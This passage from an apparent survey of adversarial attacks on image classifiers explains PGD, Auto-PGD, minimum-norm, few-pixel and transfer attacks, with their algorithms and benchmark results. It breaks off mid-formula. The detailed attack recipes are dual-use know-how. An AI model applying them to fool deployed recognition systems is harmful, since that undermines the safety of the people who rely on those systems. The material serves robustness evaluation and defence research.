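Mądry and colleagues found something similar in real networks. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended at many different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region and lay in directions nearly at right angles to one another. Yet for any one image the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

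The experiment shows only that restarting PGD on the same loss rarely finds a much higher peak of that loss. Every run used the same update rule and cross-entropy loss, so the experiment could not reveal a weakness in either. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that isolated, higher peaks might exist.

Adversarial training with PGD attacks each training image and then updates the weights on the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the worst-case loss fell steadily. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven PGD steps per image, so each update required about eight gradient computations instead of one.

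Small networks could not cope with this training and learned to output the same class for every image. With the larger budgets, training on fast gradient sign examples gave no protection against PGD, because the network adapted to the narrow set of examples that the method produces. PGD training of larger networks gave these accuracies:

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
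|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 or 30 steps | 94.0% | 46.8% |

An ordinary MNIST network fell to 6.4% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method alone. The ℓ∞ results for networks trained to resist PGD have held up well. Four years later, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, listed accuracies of 88.0% on MNIST and 44.0% on CIFAR-10 from the best evaluations of these defences. PGD had come within about two percentage points of both figures, but it was much less reliable on some other defences.

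### Step size and choice of loss

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to two settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer adds little. A very small step delays the plateau but doesn't improve the result.

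Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε and may halve it at checkpoints that become more frequent towards the end. In a run of 100 iterations, these fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step if the highest loss found has not increased since then and the previous checkpoint left the step unchanged. After each halving, it resumes from the best image so far. Every move also includes a quarter of the previous one, as momentum. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

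The second problem is the one that had protected distilled networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇f_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇fᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its logits by a constant never changes a label, but it has a drastic effect on the gradient:

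| Logits | 1 − p_y | Probability of the second class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.67 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.67 |

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone would not stop it. But 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so every coefficient in the last row becomes exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

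The Carlini–Wagner logit difference avoids the softmax, but its value still grows with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could cause trouble there too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(f_y − maxᵢ≠y fᵢ) / (f_π₁ − f_π₃)

Here f_π₁ and f_π₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only if the model misclassifies the image.

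Croce and Hein tested both changes on 43 defended models under ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column shows results for the version of PGD that did best most often, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
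| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 percentage points, while adapting the step lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. The loss mattered more than adapting the step, at least when the fixed step was already well chosen. Auto-PGD doesn't require choosing a fixed step, and it beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 to 37 of the 43 models, depending on the loss. The two logit-based losses had similar averages, but on single models the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better.

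A poor combination of attack settings can hide a defence's complete failure. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with a special loss and no adversarial examples. PGD on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 90.2% with a step of either ε/10 or ε/2. After they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. In the paper that introduced Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein also included it in AutoAttack, a suite of attacks for testing defences.

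### DDN: separating direction from length

PGD and Auto-PGD measure robustness at one perturbation budget per run. A minimum-norm attack measures it at every budget in a single run. In 2018 the leading ℓ2 attack of this kind was still Carlini–Wagner, which required a long search for its penalty weight, c. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, so no single value could replace the search.

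The DDN attack has no penalty weight. At each iteration, it changes the direction of the perturbation δ by taking a step of set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy, then rescales δ to length ε. The next ε is 5% shorter if the current image fools the model and 5% longer if it doesn't, so the image moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the direction improves. An initial length of 1 can shrink to 0.006 in 100 iterations, about the effect of changing one pixel value by one and a half brightness levels. Because the step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, DDN can also make progress when gradients are very small at the start, as long as they have not vanished entirely.

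Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. Each cell gives the mean ℓ2 distance of successful attacks and the total run time:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396; 857 s | 1.456; 1.5 s | 1.424; 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154; 1,793 s | 0.150; 4.7 s | 0.148; 48 s |
| ImageNet | 0.469; 127,756 s | 0.383; 594 s | 0.362; 5,934 s |

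Running time on ImageNet fell from 35 hours to 10 minutes. The 10-minute run failed to fool the model on 0.4% of the images, while a run of 300 iterations fooled it on every image.

DeepFool did surprisingly well in the same test. Its mean distance on ImageNet (0.380) was smaller than Carlini–Wagner's (0.469), and its median (0.266) was smaller than DDN's (0.319), although it failed on 1.5% of images. Carlini and Wagner had found DeepFool's perturbations almost three times as large as their own on the same type of network. Both teams had rewritten or ported a rival's attack, so implementation may explain part of such differences. DeepFool was clearly weaker on defended networks. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.1% accuracy under DeepFool but 69.9% under DDN.

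That network also shows the limits of PGD as a test. Mądry and colleagues had trained it against ℓ∞ attacks but reported that it was also fairly accurate against ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.5. When Rony and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that DDN, Carlini–Wagner or DeepFool found for each image, its accuracy was only 38.6% at an ℓ2 norm of 2.0. Their own network, which they trained on DDN examples, was 74.8% accurate at the same norm. The comparison favours their network because only theirs was trained against ℓ2 attacks.

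### FAB: returning to the original image

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a boundary, and nothing in its steps keeps it near the original image. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) of Croce and Hein corrects both faults. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary with the nearest class by a flat surface and recalculates this surface at every iteration. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the nearest point on the flat surface to the current image, and also the nearest point to the original. Both calculations respect the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips afterwards.
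2. Move to a weighted average of the two points, slightly overshooting the surface.
3. If the new image fools the model, record it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards the original and continue from there.

The weight on the original's point depends on the two distances to the surface. If the current image is 0.02 away and the original is 0.5 away, the weight is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%. In the experiments on small images, it never exceeded 10%. The flat approximation is accurate only near the current image, so the attack relies mostly on the nearby point and uses the original's point to shift the result slightly back toward the original. After the last iteration, three forward passes refine the result along the line to the original.

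FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all logits by a constant does not change its result. On the CIFAR-10 network where PGD had left 90.2% accuracy, FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

Croce and Hein compared average robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five budgets per norm, with 100 starts for both FAB and PGD. Under ℓ∞, FAB lowered accuracy to 45.5% and PGD to 46.1%. Under ℓ2, FAB lowered it to 35.6%, while PGD and Carlini–Wagner lowered it only to about 45%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger in both norms. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 10 starts took 1,209 seconds, Carlini–Wagner took 3,691, and PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 to cover all five budgets. Reusing results between budgets would shorten PGD's time, but it would still be slower than FAB.

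The attack requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because finding the nearest boundary takes a gradient for each class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein suggest a version that approaches the boundary with one likely class at a time.

### FMN: a limit instead of a fixed length

DDN is fast but works only for ℓ2. It forces δ to have length exactly ε at every iteration, which restricts the search too much under other norms, especially those that favour a few large changes. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues treats ε as an upper limit instead. It takes a gradient step, projects δ only if its norm exceeds ε, and then adjusts ε. FMN works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with a different projection for each.

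FMN also calculates its first limits instead of asking the user for one. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + (f_y − maxᵢ≠y fᵢ) / ‖g‖_q

where g is the gradient of the logit difference and 1/p + 1/q = 1. This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, so for the linear four-pixel model the first ℓ∞ limit would already be the right answer, 0.25. In a neural network the estimate is only approximate, so once the attack has succeeded it lowers the limit by a small percentage after each success and raises it after each failure. The percentage shrinks over the run, which lets the attack settle at the boundary. DDN keeps its 5% throughout.

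Pintor and colleagues gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes per image and tuned its settings. They report that FMN found smaller perturbations in less time than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and roughly matched the best ℓ2 attacks. FMN still converges to a local optimum that may not be the global one.

Later work kept the adjustment of ε as it was and focused on the gradient step. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) lets a search program choose the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. *HO-FMN* (2024) also begins with no limit on ε, so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

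### ALMA and PDPGD: adjusting the weight during the attack

Unlike DDN and FAB, penalty methods such as Carlini–Wagner can minimise almost any differentiable measure of perturbation size, not just a norm with a convenient projection. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced ALMA, an attack that keeps this flexibility but removes the separate search over c. ALMA adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

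In the textbook method, the constraint is g(δ) ≤ 0, which here means that the correct class must not lead. The algorithm attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint, minimises the combined objective, and then updates λ to max(0, λ + ρg), where ρ is a positive constant. If the correct class leads by 3 and ρ is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3. Once a wrong class leads, g is negative and λ falls, so the size of δ counts for more in the objective. The multiplier has the same role as c, but it changes as the attack progresses.

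The textbook version was too slow to compete because it completes a full minimisation before each update of λ. ALMA updates δ and λ together at every step, smooths λ with a moving average and adapts the step size to the chosen distance. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* claims a speed comparable to that of attacks built for one distance. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2, ALMA can minimise CIEDE2000, which measures visible colour difference; SSIM, which compares the structure of two images; and LPIPS, which compares their features in a neural network. These three measures may reflect human vision better than a norm does.

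Some norms are hard to minimise by gradient descent even when the weight is right, as Carlini and Wagner found with ℓ∞. *PDPGD* (primal-dual proximal gradient descent, 2021) combines two techniques to address this. The primal-dual method alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weight on the constraint. The proximal step handles the norm separately from the gradient of the loss, by solving a small problem that balances the norm against the distance moved. For ℓ1, this step shrinks every entry towards 0 by a fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that amount in absolute value to 0. If the amount is 0.04, the perturbation (0.30, −0.05, 0.02) becomes (0.26, −0.01, 0). On CIFAR-10, *PDPGD* reports ℓ2 perturbations slightly smaller than those of DDN and FAB.

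## 2015–2026: attacks that change only a few pixels

Most of the attacks described so far spread a faint change over the whole image. A few-pixel attack may change a pixel as much as the valid range allows, but the attacker has to choose which pixels to change. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, which gives about 9.3 trillion possible sets of five. Even if each chosen pixel could take only the eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 1, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ altered images to test.

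Against a linear classifier, an attacker works out how far each pixel alone can lower the score and changes the best ones, because the effects add up. In a neural network, pixels interact. The non-linear four-pixel classifier from the PGD example contains the term 40(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5), and both pixels start at 0.5. Changing either one alone has no effect, but setting one to 1 and the other to 0 lowers the score by 10. An attacker who checks only the gradient at the original image, or tests pixels one at a time, would miss this pair. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) points out that minimising the number of changed pixels is NP-hard, so practical attacks rely on shortcuts.

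Some researchers count changed pixels, while others count changed colour values, of which a 32 by 32 image has 3,072, or three per pixel. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) explains that the usual training budget of 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 equals 360 colour values. A change to 24 colour values can affect anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels.

### The saliency-map attack

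In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ranked pixels by their effect on all the classes at once. For each pixel i, their attack computes two slopes just before the softmax: aᵢ, the rate at which the target class's output rises as the pixel gets brighter, and bᵢ, the sum of the same rates for all other classes. A pixel is useful if aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative, and its rank depends on aᵢ·|bᵢ|.

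Few pixels meet both conditions on their own, so the attack ranks pairs of pixels by adding their slopes. In an example from the paper, one pixel has slopes of 5 and 0.1 and another has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their combined slopes are 4.5 and −5.9, whose product has an absolute value of about 26.6. The attack turns both pixels of the best pair fully white, removes them from the search and recomputes the slopes. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

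Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 greyscale MNIST digits and tried to make a LeNet network misclassify each one as each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts. The white dots are visible, but online participants still identified about 90% of the digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of the unaltered digits.

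The attack never reverses a choice. It compares pairs of input values, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. An ImageNet input with 150,528 colour values has 11 billion pairs, so Modas and colleagues did not test the attack on ImageNet.

### EAD: shrinking small changes to zero

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, avoided choosing pixels explicitly. They added an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

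minimise c · h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here h is the logit difference from that attack, and β sets the strength of the new penalty. The ℓ2 term pushes small changes in colour values toward zero only weakly, so many tiny changes remain, whereas the ℓ1 term pushes equally hard on changes of any size. After each gradient step on the other two terms, EAD shrinks every change by β and sets the smallest ones to zero, as PDPGD later did.

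The shrinking step was essential. When Chen and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable instead, raising β from 0 to 0.01 left the mean ℓ1 norm on MNIST at about 22. With shrinking, the same increase reduced the norm from 22.6 to 13.6.

EAD made the attacked networks assign every image tested to a randomly chosen target class. Compared with Carlini–Wagner, it reduced the mean ℓ1 norm from 13.6 to 6.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 232 to 41 on ImageNet, where the attacked network was Inception v3. The largest change to any ImageNet colour value rose from 0.03 to 0.29. But a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm can still change many values. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports that EAD's median perturbation changed 90 of the 3,072 colour values on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 800 on another.

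### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reduced the number of changed pixels to one. The attack uses differential evolution to search for the pixel's column, row and new red, green and blue values. This search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

The search starts with 400 random candidates. To create a new one, it takes an existing candidate and adds half the difference between two others. If their pixels are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the new column is 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13, and the same rule sets the row and the colour. The new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 generations.

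The table gives the share of images for which Su and colleagues found a pixel that changed the answer:

| Network | Noisy CIFAR-10 images from Kaggle | Same images, random pixel changes | Original CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The results on the original images are a better guide than those on the Kaggle images, which contain added noise and other alterations and include some that the networks already misclassified. On the first two networks, random changes succeeded more than half as often as the attack, so the evolutionary search explains only part of its success. On ImageNet, altering one pixel changed AlexNet's classification of 16% of 150 images, with a mean confidence of only 23% in the wrong class.

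On the Kaggle images, attacks that changed three pixels succeeded 86.5% of the time against the all convolutional network, and attacks that changed five pixels succeeded 86.3% of the time against Network in Network. The one-pixel search averaged 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per CIFAR-10 image.

### SparseFool: following a flat boundary within the pixel range

An ℓ1 version of DeepFool changes few pixels because the shortest ℓ1 path to a flat boundary changes only one value. Modas and colleagues found that it fooled VGG-16 on almost all ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 in a 224 by 224 image. However, many of the new pixel values were outside the valid range, and clipping them to that range reduced the fooling rate to 13%.

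SparseFool respects the range while it searches:

1. Run the ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, and treat the boundary there as flat.
2. Take the colour value with the largest weight in the equation of that flat boundary. Move it until the image reaches the boundary or the value reaches its limit.
3. If the image has not reached the boundary, leave that value at its limit and continue with the next-largest weight.
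4. If the network's label has still not changed, because the real boundary is curved, start again from the altered image.

The third step handles the case from the linear example where the first pixel reached its limit. In practice, SparseFool works better with a target somewhat beyond the boundary, but it then changes more pixels.

SparseFool changed 2.9 times fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack on MNIST and 2.4 times fewer on CIFAR-10, where it was also 15.5 times faster. The comparison favours SparseFool because it always moves an image towards a nearby class, while the saliency-map attack had to reach a random one. On ImageNet, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that SparseFool changed an average of 0.21% of the pixels, or about 105 in a 224 by 224 image, and took 7 seconds per image.

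However, when Cinà and colleagues ran SparseFool on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, its median perturbation changed practically all of the 3,072 colour values on three of them. Either the flat approximation fails badly on these networks or the implementation had a fault.

### CornerSearch and PGD-ℓ0

Croce and Hein presented two more attacks in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019). One of them, CornerSearch, changes one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours, ranks these changes by their effect on the model's scores, and then tests combinations of the most effective ones. Testing the single-pixel changes takes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 (8 colours × 1,024 pixels), fewer than the one-pixel attack usually needed, but 401,408 on ImageNet. The ranking can miss pixels that work only in combination.

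PGD-ℓ0 instead takes a gradient step on the whole image, keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and restores the rest. This projection is exact and takes little compute, but it can discard a pixel before its change has grown large enough to matter. In a comparison with a budget of 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of images, SparseFool on 49.4% and PGD-ℓ0 on 39.3%. SparseFool was about 55 times faster than CornerSearch.

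### ℓ1-APGD: two limits at once

Earlier versions of PGD for ℓ1 budgets had the same weakness as the ℓ1 version of DeepFool. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that these attacks were suboptimal because they did not treat the ℓ1 limit and the pixel range as one constraint.

Suppose a gradient step would raise two pixel values by 0.8 and 0.4, but the ℓ1 limit is 0.6 and the first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its maximum of 1. Projecting onto the ℓ1 limit alone gives (0.5, 0.1), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses only a third of the ℓ1 limit. The change nearest to the original step that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.4).

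ℓ1-APGD computes this combined projection exactly and adapts its step size, much as Auto-PGD does. Croce and Hein used it to show that earlier work had overestimated robustness to ℓ1 attacks. It does not directly minimise the number of changed values, however. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared it with a Frank–Wolfe attack, another constrained optimisation method, under an almost identical norm (p = 1.01). ℓ1-APGD's perturbations were sparser by a softer measure, but on most models they changed more values. The number of changes therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the norm.

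### Sparse-RS: random search

*Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced an attack that uses only the model's scores. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the new set only if the loss improves. At first it swaps 80% of the set, which is 16 pixels when k is 20, and later only one or two.

Random search can work despite trillions of possible sets because it can collect helpful pixels one by one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) works through a simplified case in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack that may change 20 pixels needs at least 10 helpful ones. A search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, whereas a blind search that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. The calculation assumes that the effects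 of pixels add up. This seems reasonable for single swaps, because in real networks the effect of a swap correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the effects of its two parts.

### σ-zero: a smooth count

The pixel count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. It stays the same when a change shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, then drops by one when the change reaches zero. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth function:

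ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A large change contributes almost 1 and a very small one almost 0. For δ = (0.5, 0.03, 0) and σ = 0.001, the three terms are 0.996, 0.474 and 0, which gives 1.47 instead of the true count of 2. The approximation is useful because of its slope. Each term's slope is 2δᵢσ/(δᵢ² + σ)², which is about 0.016 for the change of 0.5 and 16.6 for the change of 0.03. The penalty therefore pushes the small change toward zero about a thousand times harder than the large one, whereas an ℓ1 penalty would push equally on both. Lowering σ to 0.00001 would bring the count to 1.99, but the slope at 0.03 would drop to 0.7.

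Cinà and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms:

L(x + δ) + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d

While the model classifies the image correctly, L is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus 1. Once the model misclassifies the image, L is 0. The second term never exceeds 1, so a misclassified image never has a higher total than a correctly classified one, and the attack doesn't need to search for a weight such as Carlini and Wagner's c.

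Each of the 1,000 iterations then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the sum and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1. While the model is still right, the logit term usually dominates. Once that term vanishes, the rescaling brings the much smaller gradient of the count up to full strength.
2. Take a step and clip the image to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and gradually decreases.
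3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to exactly zero. With the initial τ of 0.3, the perturbation (0.5, 0.03, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, 0).
4. Raise τ if the image fools the model and lower it if it doesn't. The adjustment is 1% of the current step size, so the threshold settles as the attack proceeds.
5. Save the perturbation if it fools the model with fewer changes than any before.

The threshold is indispensable. Without it, the smooth count led the attack to change every colour value by a small amount.

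The table gives the median number of changed colour values, so lower is better. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 460 | 572 |
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 34 | 7 | 31 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 23 |

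All four attacks eventually succeeded on every image. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image the model already gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original. It came closest to matching σ-zero, but took 232 seconds per image on the ResNet-18, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

σ-zero also did well with fixed budgets. With at most 24 colour values on the CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞, it succeeded on 77.1% of images, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS and 38.2% for PGD-ℓ0. With 100 values on the ResNet-18, it succeeded on 99.7% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. It also led the ℓ0 attacks in AttackBench, a benchmark with the same first author.

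### Why counting pixels changes the ranking

The attacks rank differently when the budget counts whole pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave several attacks 10,000 iterations or queries each. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sPGD, which alternates between gradient steps on a mask that selects the pixels and steps on their colours. The ensemble combines two versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS, and the sPGD column shows the better version.

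| Network and pixel budget | PGD-ℓ0 | σ-zero | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18, 5 pixels | 23.5% | 26.7% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞, 20 pixels | 23.7% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against sPGD, 20 pixels | 85.1% | 85.8% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
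| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 pixels | 48.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, transformer trained against ℓ∞, 50 pixels | 55.1% | 37.2% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

σ-zero is much weaker than Sparse-RS on CIFAR-10 here, although it was stronger in its own paper. The unit probably explains much of the difference. σ-zero penalises each colour value separately, so it has no reason to use all three colours of a pixel that it has already changed. Sparse-RS also had 10,000 queries instead of 2,000. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) addresses the question of units with another smooth count, which can cover colour values, pixels or groups of pixels.

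The third row shows a common mistake in testing defences. The network, trained on sPGD examples, kept 80.5% accuracy under sPGD but only 61.4% under Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients.

Few-pixel attacks also make adversarial training harder. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* attributes this to a less smooth loss, which arises because two allowed perturbations can be far apart. On CIFAR-10, two perturbations that each change up to 360 colour values can be 26.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 3.5 under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

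*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which responds to a weakness of gradients in this setting. Gradients predict the effect of small changes, but a few-pixel attack makes the largest changes possible. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and real effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04.

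GRS therefore uses the gradient only to suggest swaps. It favours pixels with a large predicted effect but still picks others at random, and it sets each new colour value to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. It follows the gradient more strictly when choosing which pixels to remove, because the gradient is more reliable for pixels that have already changed. Like Sparse-RS, GRS keeps a swap only if it actually improves the attack. When GRS accepted every swap instead, the accuracy remaining after the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

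GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it in 17 of 18 main tests, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. On the network trained against sPGD, using the gradient's predictions made the attack stronger even though they were negatively correlated with the real effects, and this result remains unexplained.

### Sparse attacks on segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian, so an attacker has to change many labels instead of one. *SegPAR* (2026) presents a decision-based attack on such models. The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is mean intersection over union, which compares each predicted region with the true one and equals 1 for a perfect match.

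On an adversarially trained DeepLabV3 model, SegPAR lowered this score from 0.710 to 0.428 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, by changing 4.24% of the pixels with 878 queries. On VOC2012, a set of everyday photographs, it lowered the score from 0.828 to 0.297 by changing 2.73% of the pixels with 823 queries. The strongest earlier black-box attack in the comparison lowered the VOC2012 score only to 0.543 and changed 4.39% of the pixels. Attacks on classifiers need to change a much smaller share, such as 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or 0.1%.

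## 2016–2026: attacks computed on one model and used on another

A company that offers image recognition online does not publish its model's gradients, so an attacker may have to rely on the transferability that Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because the perturbation lines up with a network's weights, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Klause and Bunzel (2025) report in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* that Liu and colleagues later showed that this explanation fails for networks trained on ImageNet.

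Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that an attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one. The attacker sends images to the target, records the label returned for each, and trains a substitute network on these pairs. The attacker can then compute gradients on the substitute without further queries to the target. In the same year, Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation on several surrogates at once and used it to attack models whose training data they didn't know.

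Klause and Bunzel tried to predict which networks share mistakes. They measured the similarity of standard image classifiers using a score that approaches 1 when the layers of two networks respond to the same images in the same pattern. The scores for whole networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. Early layers, which detect edges and textures, were the most alike. A decision tree could predict with over 90% accuracy how often some kinds of attack would transfer, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

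### Why ten steps can transfer worse than one

An attack that is nearly perfect on the surrogate may transfer badly. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and tried them on other models. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older network, on 54.6%. The basic iterative method, which they call I-FGSM, took ten small steps and fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on 36.5%.

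The usual explanation is overfitting. The surrogate's loss depends partly on features that other networks also use and partly on quirks of its own training, and each further gradient step fits the perturbation more closely to those quirks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the resulting perturbation as too specialised to the surrogate's local gradients.

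The step size probably matters too. With Wang and colleagues' budget of 16/255, each of the ten steps is 1.6/255, so a pixel value reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. If six go up and four go down, it ends 3.2/255 from where it began. FGSM moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full 16/255, unless that would take it outside the valid range.

### Momentum and neighbouring gradients

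The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

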